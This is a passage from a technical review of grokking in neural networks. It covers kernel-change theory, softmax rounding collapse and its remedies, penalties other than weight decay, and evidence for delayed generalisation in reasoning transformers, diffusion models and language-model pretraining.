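- λ is above zero and shrinks as a power of α

The smoothness assumption again excludes ReLU networks. The general theorem also doesn't guarantee grokking, because the early solution might already generalise or the late one might not.

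Lyu and colleagues show both possibilities with a larger version of the four-weight model. In one task, each input had 100,000 values and the answer depended on three of them. Trained on 256 examples, the model fitted them quickly and generalised much later, because the late solution favours rules that depend on few values. When they chose a rule that suited the early solution instead, test accuracy reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%, an effect they call misgrokking.

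Another experiment allows a rough check of the formula. A model learned to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The theory predicts that a lazy model fills every unseen entry with zero, except where the mirror-image entry is known. Training loss became small after about 10 updates, and test loss fell after about 1,000,000. The formula gives 230,000 updates, which is too early by a factor of about four. The four-weight model also makes most of its improvement after (log α)/λ, so the formula's estimate should be somewhat early here too.

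The modular addition experiment used a two-layer ReLU network, which the theorem doesn't cover. The network fitted its training set, 40% of the addition table modulo 97, within a million updates and generalised after about ten million. With η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, 1/(ηλ) is five million updates, so the delay has the expected order of magnitude. Larger initial weights and weaker decay both lengthened the delay.

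### How a leftover error can reshape the kernel

The theorem describes the solutions on either side of the switch, but not how the kernel changes between them. Pracher and colleagues propose that a small training error drives this change. The error remains because weight decay prevents the network's outputs from matching their targets exactly, even though the network already gives the right training answers.

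Take a homogeneous network of degree D, so that multiplying the weights by k multiplies the outputs by k^D. Decay shrinks the weights at rate λ and therefore shrinks the outputs at rate Dλ. Now consider one pattern across the training outputs, such as a Fourier component of the correct answers. Let y be the size of this pattern in the targets, f its size in the network's outputs, and σ = f − y the error. The kernel strength Λ is the rate at which the gradient removes an error with this pattern. Together, the gradient and decay give

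dσ/dt = −Λσ − Dλf = −(Λ + Dλ)σ − Dλy

If Λ is fixed, the error stops changing when

σ = −Dλ y / (Λ + Dλ)

so the fraction of the target that remains unfitted is Dλ/(Λ + Dλ). With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, it is 0.2% for a pattern with Λ = 10 and 50% for one with Λ = 0.02. The largest relative errors are therefore in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

The λ in this formula is relative to the weight that the loss gives one squared error. Pracher and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97 with the optimiser's weight decay set to 0.000025. Their loss averaged the squared errors over about 230,000 outputs, so this setting corresponds to λ = 2.88.

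The next step is the effect of the error on the kernel. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the team derives the approximate equation

dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ

where a measures how much correcting the error also strengthens the kernel along the same pattern. The error is negative because the output is too small, so if a is positive, the first term increases Λ. The second term is the direct shrinkage from decay. Substituting the leftover error gives

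dΛ/dt = 2λ [a y / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

Patterns present in the targets can therefore grow, while patterns with y = 0 fade. The growth takes a time of order 1/λ, as expected from the factor 2λ. For example, if a = y = 1 and λ = 0.01, the leftover error is 3.8% when the kernel strength Λ is 0.5. Λ then takes about 37 units of time to rise to 0.9 and eventually settles at 0.99. With half the weight decay, the same rise takes about 71 units.

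A stronger kernel lets the network express a larger share of the pattern, Λ/(Λ + 2λ). If unseen pairs depend on the same Fourier patterns, their margins rise too, and test accuracy jumps when many of those margins cross zero at about the same time. The equations describe only training outputs, so for this last step the team assumes that the network generalises once Λ passes some threshold.

### What the kernel measurements support

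Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer network on half of the unordered pairs modulo 97 to see whether the kernel keeps changing after the network fits its data. They averaged the kernel over examples with the same answer, which gave a 97-by-97 table of how learning one answer affects the score of another. The table's periodic structure sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had stopped rising for much of that time. Its leading eigenvectors became waves across the answers, as the Fourier solution requires.

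This is good evidence that features keep developing after fitting, but only weak evidence for the equation for Λ. The team rescaled the table to remove changes in the kernel's overall size, so it shows the pattern but not the absolute growth. They also did not measure Λ in the optimiser grids. The starting value and threshold they fitted there differ by only 0.03%, and they treat both as effective constants of a simplified model. Their experiment with early kernel alignment supports the direction of the effect, but it changed many Fourier patterns at once.

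The derivation also requires squared error, coupled weight decay and full-batch gradient flow, and it follows one pattern at a time as if the others didn't interfere. The coupling a must be positive and change slowly, which the team assumes but doesn't prove. The leftover error must also settle faster than Λ changes. It settles at rate Λ + 2λ, so this assumption is least safe for the weakest patterns, which have the largest errors.

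Biases, layer normalisation and attention break homogeneity. Without it, the error still contributes to the change in the kernel for any differentiable network trained with squared error, but the simple coefficients no longer apply. The team found similar timing in transformers, but this can't confirm the mechanism because models with fixed features can produce the same 1/(ηλ) delay.

Without weight decay, the leftover error would eventually vanish. A network could still learn features before then, since training accuracy can reach 100% well before the error is gone. In one modular addition network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay, the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%.

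A change in the kernel also isn't enough, because the new features have to suit the task. Pracher and colleagues cite image classification work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), in which the NTK changed substantially before test performance improved. The improvement followed changes in the network's internal representations more closely.

According to Pracher and colleagues, Yuandong Tian's 2026 paper *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* divides the process further, deriving a lazy stage, a stage in which features develop independently, and a stage in which they interact. Pracher and colleagues' own equations roughly match the first two stages, with an almost fixed kernel during fitting and then separate growth along each pattern. The equations omit the interactions of the third stage, which could matter in modular addition because a network needs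 several frequencies together to separate the right answer from its neighbours.

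## Does grokking happen without weight decay?

Networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, and that network generalised after nearly a million updates. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no improvement on unseen sums when they trained without regularisation.

Training length probably explains part of the conflict. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 updates, whereas the division network had barely begun to generalise after 100,000. The division network also trained on half of its table, compared with 30% for Nanda and colleagues' network, and a slightly smaller training set can make the delay much longer. Both teams used cross-entropy and a version of Adam, so neither the loss nor the optimiser obviously explains the difference.

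Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied what happens between these two outcomes. They trained feed-forward networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With larger training sets, it began to rise but stopped abruptly when rounding errors started to remove the gradient for a large share of the training examples.

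### How rounding removes the gradient

The cross-entropy loss on one example depends only on a margin m. Here m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, which makes it slightly smaller than the margin over the best wrong answer. The loss and its gradient with respect to the correct logit are

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)),  gradient = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

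As m grows, e^(−m) becomes tiny, and the computer has to add it to 1. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss and gradient are then both zero. This happens when m passes 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, according to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, a Google DeepMind preprint by Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026).

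Suppose the correct logit is 9 and two wrong ones are −9. The true gradient on the correct logit is about −3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software returns zero. The gradients on the two wrong logits remain nonzero because the computer never adds them to 1.

Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. To check that it can stop generalisation, they set the correct logit's gradient to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way. They also varied the precision of the softmax calculation. Networks stopped improving earlier and reached lower test accuracy when it used 16-bit numbers than when it used 64-bit numbers.

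However, the networks trained on 40% of the pairs still didn't generalise at higher precision. Barron and colleagues also note that Nanda and colleagues had already used 64-bit arithmetic to reduce such errors. The 32-bit limit therefore can't explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks failed without regularisation. Those networks may have reached the 64-bit limit, or needed more updates.

### Why the logits keep growing

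A network that already fits its data can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. They found that after their networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. They argue that this delays generalisation, because little of each update improves the features, and that it eventually causes softmax collapse.

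With plain gradient descent, the margins would take a very long time to reach the rounding limit. In the simplest case, a margin grows at the rate dm/dt = e^(−m). If it starts at zero, then

m = log(1 + t)

The margin is 6.9 at t = 1,000, 13.8 at t = 1 million, and 16.6 at about t = 16 million. Each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

This slow growth can have some of the same effect as weight decay. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on this kind of loss gradually turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for their norm. A weak norm penalty favours the same direction. But the weights turn at a logarithmic rate, so a network relying on this effect could need an enormous number of updates.

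Adam speeds up this growth because it rescales gradients, so even a tiny gradient can move a weight by about the full learning rate. Networks trained with Adam can therefore reach the rounding limit early in training. In one experiment by Barron and colleagues, this took about 1,250 updates.

### Restoring generalisation without decay

Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows and shrinks much more slowly:

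s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0,  s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer's probability is 10/10.2, or 98%, and the loss is 0.02, which is large enough for training to continue.

Feed-forward networks trained with StableMax and no regularisation grokked on three standard tasks, including the 40% setting where test accuracy had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax. Their weight norm rose substantially throughout, so they needed neither weight decay nor a falling norm to grok.

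StableMax does more than prevent rounding errors, though. It is equivalent to applying softmax to logarithmically compressed logits, so the gradient shrinks much more slowly as the logits grow, even in exact arithmetic. The experiment shows that a different loss can replace weight decay, but it doesn't show that rounding was the only reason the original networks failed.

The second remedy, called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the logits. If scaling the weights θ scales the logits, the remaining gradient is

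g⊥ = g − [(g · θ)/(θ · θ)] θ

On addition modulo 113, networks trained this way generalised quickly, without a long plateau. A plain gradient step along g⊥ is perpendicular to the weights θ, so it raises their squared norm by only η²‖g⊥‖². The method therefore limits the norm without weight decay, much as Liu and colleagues did by rescaling the weights after every update.

How a network's inputs are encoded also affects whether it needs regularisation. Prieto and colleagues normally gave each number its own input position, which makes individual pairs easy to memorise. When they assigned each number a random string of 14 bits, training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation. The addition table was the same in both cases, so the task alone doesn't determine whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy.

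### Slingshots

Before this work on rounding, Thilak and colleagues (2022) had noticed another way in which Adam might replace weight decay. After a network had fitted its data, long stretches of near-zero training loss alternated with sudden spikes, and test accuracy jumped at the spikes. They named this the slingshot mechanism. Barron and colleagues trace it to the same rounding error, in four steps:

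1. Every example in a batch passes the rounding limit, and the gradient almost vanishes.
2. Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. If it keeps 98% of its value at each update, its square root falls about 150-fold in 500 updates.
3. Weight decay, or the surviving gradients on wrong answers, pulls a few margins back below the limit, and their full gradients return.
4. Adam divides these gradients by a very small number, which produces a large step. The loss spikes, the running average recovers and the cycle begins again.

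To test this, they rewrote the gradient on the correct logit as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). This equals the original expression but avoids subtracting 1 from a number that has rounded to 1. The spikes disappeared. This is a cleaner test of rounding than StableMax because it leaves the exact loss unchanged.

Whether the spikes help depends on what else controls the weight norm. In networks that apply layer normalisation just before the output, larger weights in the earlier layers don't enlarge the logits, but they make each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike that increases those weights therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate, which may have helped the networks that Thilak and colleagues studied.

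Without layer normalisation or decay, a single spike can undo generalisation. Barron and colleagues trained networks from five random starts to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard loss, test accuracy rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margin reached the 32-bit limit. With the corrected loss, it kept rising to 85%. On a³ + b, the spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%. These runs used an Adam constant ε of 10⁻¹⁶ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸, so Adam kept amplifying gradients it would normally have left small.

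Spikes can also do harm with weight decay. On addition modulo 31 with a decay of 1, networks averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected loss. The corrected loss was also faster from every random start. The margin should settle near log(1/ε), where decay balances Adam's shrinking steps. For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this is 18.4, just above the rounding limit. When ε is 10⁻⁷ or larger, the margin settles below the limit and the spikes don't occur.

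Slingshots are therefore an unreliable substitute for weight decay. They may have affected Power and colleagues' division run, but the experiments on other tasks can't show that slingshots caused its late generalisation.

### Penalties other than weight decay

Weight decay is one of several penalties that can move a network away from the first solution it finds. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tested two others in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favours solutions in which many weights are zero. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of a weight matrix and favours matrices that combine only a few patterns.

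The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why the choice of penalty can matter. As in the four-weight example of the previous section, its only training example is the input (2, 1) with the answer 2, and the correct rule is to copy the first number. Among the weights that fit the example, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest ordinary norm, but (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, and only (1, 0) copies the first number.

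Suppose the model has reached (0.8, 0.4) and training continues with a weak L1 penalty of strength μ. The gradient of the loss keeps the weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the penalty moves them along it at the rates

dw₁/dt = 0.2μ,  dw₂/dt = −0.4μ

The weights reach (1, 0) at t = 1/μ, after 1/(ημ) updates. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, this takes 10,000 updates. The model generalises during this drift, while its ordinary norm rises from 0.89 to 1. Weight decay would have kept the weights at (0.8, 0.4), where the model uses the wrong rule.

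Notsawo and colleagues prove a general result with the same time scale. If a network can fit its data close to its starting weights, and the learning rate η and penalty strength μ are small enough, it first fits the data and then needs on the order of 1/(ημ) further updates to reduce the penalty. This causes grokking only if solutions with a low penalty also generalise.

They then trained a network on 40% of all sums modulo 97. Both alternative penalties produced late generalisation, and a smaller ημ lengthened the delay, as it does with weight decay. Under the L1 penalty, the ordinary norm rose even as the network generalised. A delay proportional to 1/(ημ) is therefore not specific to weight decay.

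A network's structure can make an explicit penalty unnecessary. Notsawo and colleagues found that shallow linear models needed an L1 or nuclear-norm penalty to recover targets with few non-zero values or few patterns, but deeper linear networks could recover them without one. The four-weight model behaves similarly when it starts from small weights.

### Delay in linear models and kernel machines

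Linear regression can generalise late without a weight penalty or feature learning if the training inputs vary little along some directions. Suppose the training inputs have variance ν along one direction, while test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Under gradient descent, an error in the weights along that direction shrinks as e^(−νt). The error contributes a term proportional to νe^(−2νt) to the training loss and e^(−2νt) to the test loss. If ν is 0.0026, the contribution to the training loss is about 400 times smaller than the contribution to the test loss, and the error takes about 380 units of time to fall by a factor of 2.7.

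Low-variance directions are common when a model has almost as many weights as training examples. For d random features and n examples, the smallest variance is close to (1 − √(d/n))². With 400 examples, increasing the number of features from 360 to 395 lowers the smallest variance from 0.0026 to 0.00004 and raises the time scale from 380 to about 25,000.

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* analyses this kind of delay. Summarising its results, Gning and Dohmatob note that the scoring rule can make accuracy jump even though the model discovers no new representation. Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, who also wrote *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied linear classification in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2025). They found long delays when a straight boundary could only just separate the two classes, because the loss is then almost flat in some directions. Both results show that a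 delay can occur without competition between circuits or weight decay, though neither explains how a network acquires Fourier features.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found grokking on modular arithmetic in a model that does learn features but isn't a neural network. Their recursive feature machine repeatedly fits a kernel method and then rescales its inputs. The rescaling uses the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which combinations of inputs most affect the predictions:

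M = average over examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Gning and Dohmatob report that generalisation came with a block-circulant structure in the learned features. The rows of a circulant matrix are shifted copies of one another, so its eigenvectors are waves. Fourier-like features can therefore emerge without the layers of weights that weight decay normally shrinks.

### A weak signal among noisy features

Gning and Dohmatob's own preprint, from October 2026, gives a model in which the delay without decay has an exact time scale. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One input, the signal, equals εy, so it always reveals the label but is very small. The other d inputs, z, are random noise. The model predicts

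f = uv(εy) + w · z

and trains with squared error. Let s = εuv, which is the signal's contribution to the answer. The correct solution is s = 1 with no contribution from the noise.

With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the model can fit about 90% of the variation in the training labels using chance correlations with the noise. It does this early in training, and if s starts at 0.1, their formula then gives a training accuracy above 99.9%. Test accuracy stays close to 50% because those correlations don't hold for new examples.

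The remaining error drives the rest of training. If q is the fraction of the variation that the noise can't fit, about 0.1 here, then

ds/dt = 2εq s(1 − s) − 2λs

At λ = 0, s rises along an S-shaped curve over a time of order 1/(εq), so halving the signal doubles the delay. The factor s on the right makes the start especially slow, as in the equations for Fourier modes. With weight decay, s settles at

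1 − λ/(εq), or 0 if that is negative

The table follows from these equations for ε = 0.01 and a starting value of s = 0.1, once the noise weights have settled. Test accuracy is Φ(s/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is about 3(1 − s).

| Time | s, λ = 0 | Test accuracy | s, λ = 0.0001 | Test accuracy | s, λ = 0.001 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 51% | 0.10 | 51% | 0.10 | 51% |
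| 1,000 | 0.45 | 61% | 0.39 | 58% | 0.08 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 98% | 0.74 | 83% | 0.07 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.87 | 99% | 0.06 | 51% |
| Final value | 1.00 | 100% | 0.90 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 50% |

Here weight decay slows generalisation or prevents it. Without decay, test accuracy reaches 95% at about t = 1,900. A decay of 0.0001 delays this to about t = 2,540, and with any decay above roughly 0.00017, test accuracy never reaches 95%. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations with these sizes, the model grokked at λ = 0 but never reached 95% test accuracy at λ = 0.001.

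Weight decay does harm because a weak signal needs large weights. Reaching s = 1 adds at least λ/ε, or 100λ, to the penalty, while the noise solution adds only about 4.5λ. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the generalising part of the model is less efficient. It comes to dominate only because the noise can't fit the labels completely, which leaves an error for the signal to reduce.

If there are more noise inputs than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly. Then q is zero, nothing drives the signal to grow, and test accuracy stays near chance. With 395 noise inputs, just short of that point, q is only 0.0125 and the delay is far longer. With this many noise inputs, even a weight decay of 0.00001 prevented the model from reaching 95% when ε was 0.01.

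Pracher and colleagues' account of feature growth also relies on leftover training error, which weight decay maintains. Gning and Dohmatob's model shows that limits on what a network can memorise could maintain this error instead. In a large network that can memorise every example, this source of error would eventually disappear. The model also starts with the right feature among its inputs and only has to amplify it, whereas a network learning modular addition must build its features. Gning and Dohmatob leave that harder case to future work.

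### Late collapse in long runs without decay

A network that generalises without weight decay may later stop generalising. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024), Golechha observed grokking without decay while the weight norm rose. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin continued training in a similar setting for ten million updates. Their network, which they trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and enlarged starting weights, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

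Without weight decay, test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 updates and peaked at around a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The network had lost much of its ability to generalise, but its accuracy was still well above chance, which is 10% for ten digits. Prakash and Martin, in their preprint, incorrectly describe the fall as a collapse to chance.

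Softmax rounding can't be responsible, because this network used squared error and 64-bit numbers. The cause may instead be related to changes in the weights. After the collapse, a few were far larger in magnitude than the rest, including one of about −14.8 in the first layer. Prakash and Martin detected such outliers by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and checking whether its largest eigenvalues still exceeded the range expected from random numbers. They found none before the collapse and an average of 7.5 in the first layer afterwards. Some of the first-layer weights also resembled individual digits after the collapse, which suggests that the network had begun to memorise particular training images.

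A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse. Test accuracy dropped slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time, and the first layer ended with two outliers. At the learning rate used, decay alone would halve the weights about every 139,000 updates, or 72 times over the ten million updates of the run. Such weak decay acts slowly during the original delay, but over the whole run it has ample time to stop the weights from growing.

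Prakash and Martin also report a late decline in a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, though they don't give its weight decay. Average test accuracy fell from 97% in the generalising phase to 68% in the later one. In one set of measurements, the network's three main frequencies accounted for 89% of the variation in its embeddings when it generalised, but only 12% after the decline. The same frequencies still dominated the average pattern in its logits, and were stronger there than before. The generalising circuit was therefore still present, and interference from other frequencies may have caused the new errors. Varma and colleagues produced ungrokking by removing training data, but here the training set never changed.

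## Does the same transition occur in larger models and on natural data?

Experiments on modular addition support three claims that are easy to run together:

- Delayed accuracy: test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data.
- Hidden growth: the generalising circuit develops while test performance barely changes.
- Displacement: weight decay removes the memorising solution because the generalising circuit is more efficient.

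A network can show delayed accuracy, hidden growth or displacement without the other two. Researchers have found delayed accuracy and hidden growth outside modular arithmetic, but only indirect evidence of displacement. Most of the experiments use artificial data, even when the networks are larger.

### Two-step reasoning over facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine facts. For example, a network given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to output the year Barack's wife was born without writing out the intermediate step. The facts used in the experiment were 40,000 random links between 2,000 invented entities. The training set contained all of these facts and some of the two-step combinations. The network had eight layers, compared with one or two in most modular addition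 experiments.

The model fitted the training set after about 14,000 updates, and its accuracy on unseen combinations stayed at or below 9.2% until then. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many updates. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the half-life of the weights would be about 69,300 updates if the learning rate stayed constant. The delay therefore lasted about ten half-lives, far more than the 1.4 to 1.8 for modular addition based on Truong and colleagues' figures.

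The delay depended on φ, the number of two-step combinations in the training set for each single fact. In the run above, φ was 7.2. When φ was 18, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 96.7% before the network had fitted its training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed made little difference to the gap between training and test accuracy, measured in passes through the data. Boshi Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size, contrary to the idea of a critical dataset size.

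The two ideas are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the critical dataset size should grow with the dataset. Each fact can combine with about 19 others, so φ measures the share of possible combinations in the training set. That share is about 38% when φ is 7.2 and 95% when it is 18. Adding entities also gives the generalising circuit more facts to store.

The team used causal tracing to find the circuit. They replaced one of the network's internal states with the state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact and store the linking entity (Michelle, in the example). The upper layers use that entity to look up the second fact.

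The linking entity was already present when the network had just fitted its training data, but it had very little effect on the answer. Its effect then grew smoothly, so the second lookup must have formed gradually. Accuracy on unseen combinations also kept improving with further training, so the experiment doesn't show a circuit that was nearly complete while test accuracy was still flat.

Boshi Wang and colleagues explain the change by circuit efficiency, using the number of facts each circuit stores as a rough measure. When φ is 7.2, the memorising circuit has to store about 314,000 single facts and combinations. The generalising circuit stores at most 80,000, because it needs no more than two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, as this explanation predicts. However, the team didn't measure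 the weight norm that each circuit needs, so it is still an inference that the generalising circuit displaces the memorising one.

The need for two copies also explains why the network failed another test. The network learned 5% of the facts only individually, never as part of a training combination. Even after 2 million updates, it had not learned to combine these facts with each other, because nothing in training required the upper layers to store them. It slowly learned to combine them when its upper and lower halves shared weights. On a different task, comparing attributes such as the ages of two entities, networks without shared weights could combine such facts, because they look up both facts in the same layers.

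### Late accuracy without the expected circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a peer-reviewed ACL paper, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how transformers with shared weights learn to combine held-back facts. Their network fitted its training data at about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, it began to recover the right linking entity for test questions. It learned to turn that entity into the right answer later, and this ability levelled off only after 1 million updates. This is evidence of hidden growth, because the first half of the circuit was working long before the answers were reliably right.

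The team then added training combinations that used each held-back fact as both a first step and a second step, always paired with an ordinary fact. Within 300,000 updates, the network recovered the linking entity whenever it answered a test question correctly. Networks can therefore form this reasoning path without a long delay if the training data contain enough combinations. Kaiyu He and colleagues argue that grokking connects rarely practised facts to a path the network already uses for other facts.

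The result was different when the extra combinations used held-back facts only as the second step. Test accuracy still rose late, but the network didn't reach its correct answers by correctly recovering the linking entity. Test accuracy can therefore rise late without the expected circuit. The team looked for the linking entity with the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to its internal states. This method can miss an entity that the network represents in another form, so a negative result isn't conclusive by itself.

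A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence of the difference. Kaiyu He and colleagues trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and combinations of those old facts. Networks with the circuit could often use a new fact immediately as the first step. When the second step required a new fact, they recovered the right linking entity but gave the wrong answer. Networks without the circuit memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

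Two networks with similar test accuracy can therefore differ in what they can learn next. Even the networks with the circuit hadn't learned a rule they could apply to any new fact. These comparisons varied the training data, not weight decay, so they don't test displacement.

### Generating images of sums

The preprint *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied grokking in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model was given handwritten images of two letters and had to generate an image of the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate classifier checked the result.

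The model grokked after a long plateau when each letter had a single fixed image. The team always put a + b and b + a in the same set, so the model couldn't score well on the test just by reversing memorised pairs. The test set was small, though, with only about 28 of the 276 unordered pairs.

The trained diffusion model used four key frequencies and combined them as the angle-addition identities require. The expected products of sines and cosines explained 87–96% of the variance along the directions that represent the answer. These products were already present in the output of attention that feeds into the neurons, which suggests that attention does the multiplication, as in the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no such products at that stage in the networks they examined, so the diffusion model may be a better example of the clock algorithm than the transformers it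 was first proposed to explain.

Varied images made the task harder. With 256 images per letter, the one-layer model did not grok, even when the team made it wider. It grokked after they added a feed-forward layer before attention, and its test accuracy reached 94%. The added layer grouped different images of the same letter, which gave attention much cleaner inputs for the arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also report a "phase transition", but it happens while the model generates an image rather than during training. The model does the arithmetic in the early denoising steps and refines the picture in the later ones. When the researchers inserted an image of a wrong answer at step 20 of 50 or later, the model never corrected it. They analysed circuits only in trained models, so the study shows delayed accuracy and a Fourier circuit but does not show hidden growth or displacement.

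### Features that form before the loss falls

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for hidden growth on a wider range of tasks. The team trained transformer language models on ten basic algorithmic tasks. Over large ranges of computation, the loss on held-out data barely improved, and then it fell abruptly. Before the fall, the models had learned internal features that represented intermediate steps of the algorithms. Removing individual features hurt performance, so the models were relying on them.

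This result doesn't require a model to have fitted its training data first. It therefore shows that a model can make progress while its loss stays flat, but not that a memorising solution caused the flat stretch or that weight decay ended it.

Features also develop in stages during ordinary language-model pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) tracked features across saved versions of a model. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They also found causal links between these features and performance on other tasks. These results make hidden growth plausible in practical models, but the staged pattern doesn't establish that features grow while performance is flat.

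### Local grokking in language-model pretraining

The usual definition of grokking is hard to apply to pretraining, because a language model sees most of its text only about once, rather than fitting a small training set and then revisiting it thousands of times. The model is also trained to predict the next word, but researchers usually judge it by how well it answers questions or writes code.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, changed the definitions of both memorisation and generalisation. They studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each version to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

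They report local grokking, with no single delay for the whole model, and state that global grokking "cannot be found" in pretraining. They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they present, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the related texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts memorised later.

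This is weaker evidence of delayed accuracy than it appears. Li and colleagues focused on questions that the model eventually answered consistently and grouped them by when this happened, so each group's accuracy has to jump at about that time. Only the order of the two events is informative, and it depends on how the team paired the groups. They also acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. In that case, the low loss shows that the model has generalised from similar text, whereas in the modular addition experiments it reflected memorisation.

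OLMoE also changed internally after its loss on these texts had settled. This mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parts, called experts. The routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated with test accuracy, with coefficients between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. But the exact rank correlations are consistent with four to six saved versions of the model per subject, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated over so few points.

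Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a model keeps reorganising while its training loss is flat. They found shared routes but didn't identify a generalising circuit, and they didn't vary weight decay, so their results don't test whether a generalising circuit displaces a memorising one during pretraining.

### The dispute over practical relevance

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking seldom arises in real applications. This position paper from the ICML conference makes several points:

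- Most examples use small algorithmic datasets, and the delay usually shrinks as the dataset grows.
- Attempts to produce standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.
- Experiments on other kinds of data, such as handwritten digits, have relied on greatly enlarged starting weights.
- The change often looks less striking in the loss than in accuracy.

They conclude that explaining grokking for its own sake is like solving a puzzle, and that researchers should use it to test broader theories of deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) takes this approach, applying one measure of model complexity to both grokking and double descent. In both, test error kept falling after the model had fitted its training data, as the complexity measured on training inputs diverged from that measured on test inputs.

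Image networks may be a counterexample. According to *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026), Humayun and colleagues reported that grokking is widespread, including in networks trained on standard image collections. In part of Humayun and colleagues' work, the networks' resistance to images altered to fool them improved long after they had generalised. This late gain could matter in practice, but it is not a late rise in ordinary test accuracy.

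In the reasoning experiments, Boshi Wang and colleagues found a long delay before generalisation when the training set contained few of the combinations involving each fact, and almost no delay when it contained nearly all of them. Real text probably covers some facts in many contexts and others in very few. A model could therefore learn to use common facts early and rare ones much later, without any visible delay in its average accuracy. Local grokking in OLMoE would be consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet demonstrated the pattern with natural facts. Kaiyu He and colleagues also found that adding combinations to the training data works as well as training for longer, so long training would be worthwhile mainly where such data are scarce.

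Hidden growth is arguably more relevant in practice than delayed accuracy, because developers often use the loss to decide whether a model is still learning. Naidu and colleagues' results show that the loss can be misleading even in models that never go through a memorising plateau. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that research on grokking has this kind of benefit, and credit it with encouraging better measures of progress during training. They also credit it with prompting Prieto and colleagues' work on rounding errors in softmax, a function that language models use every time they predict a word.
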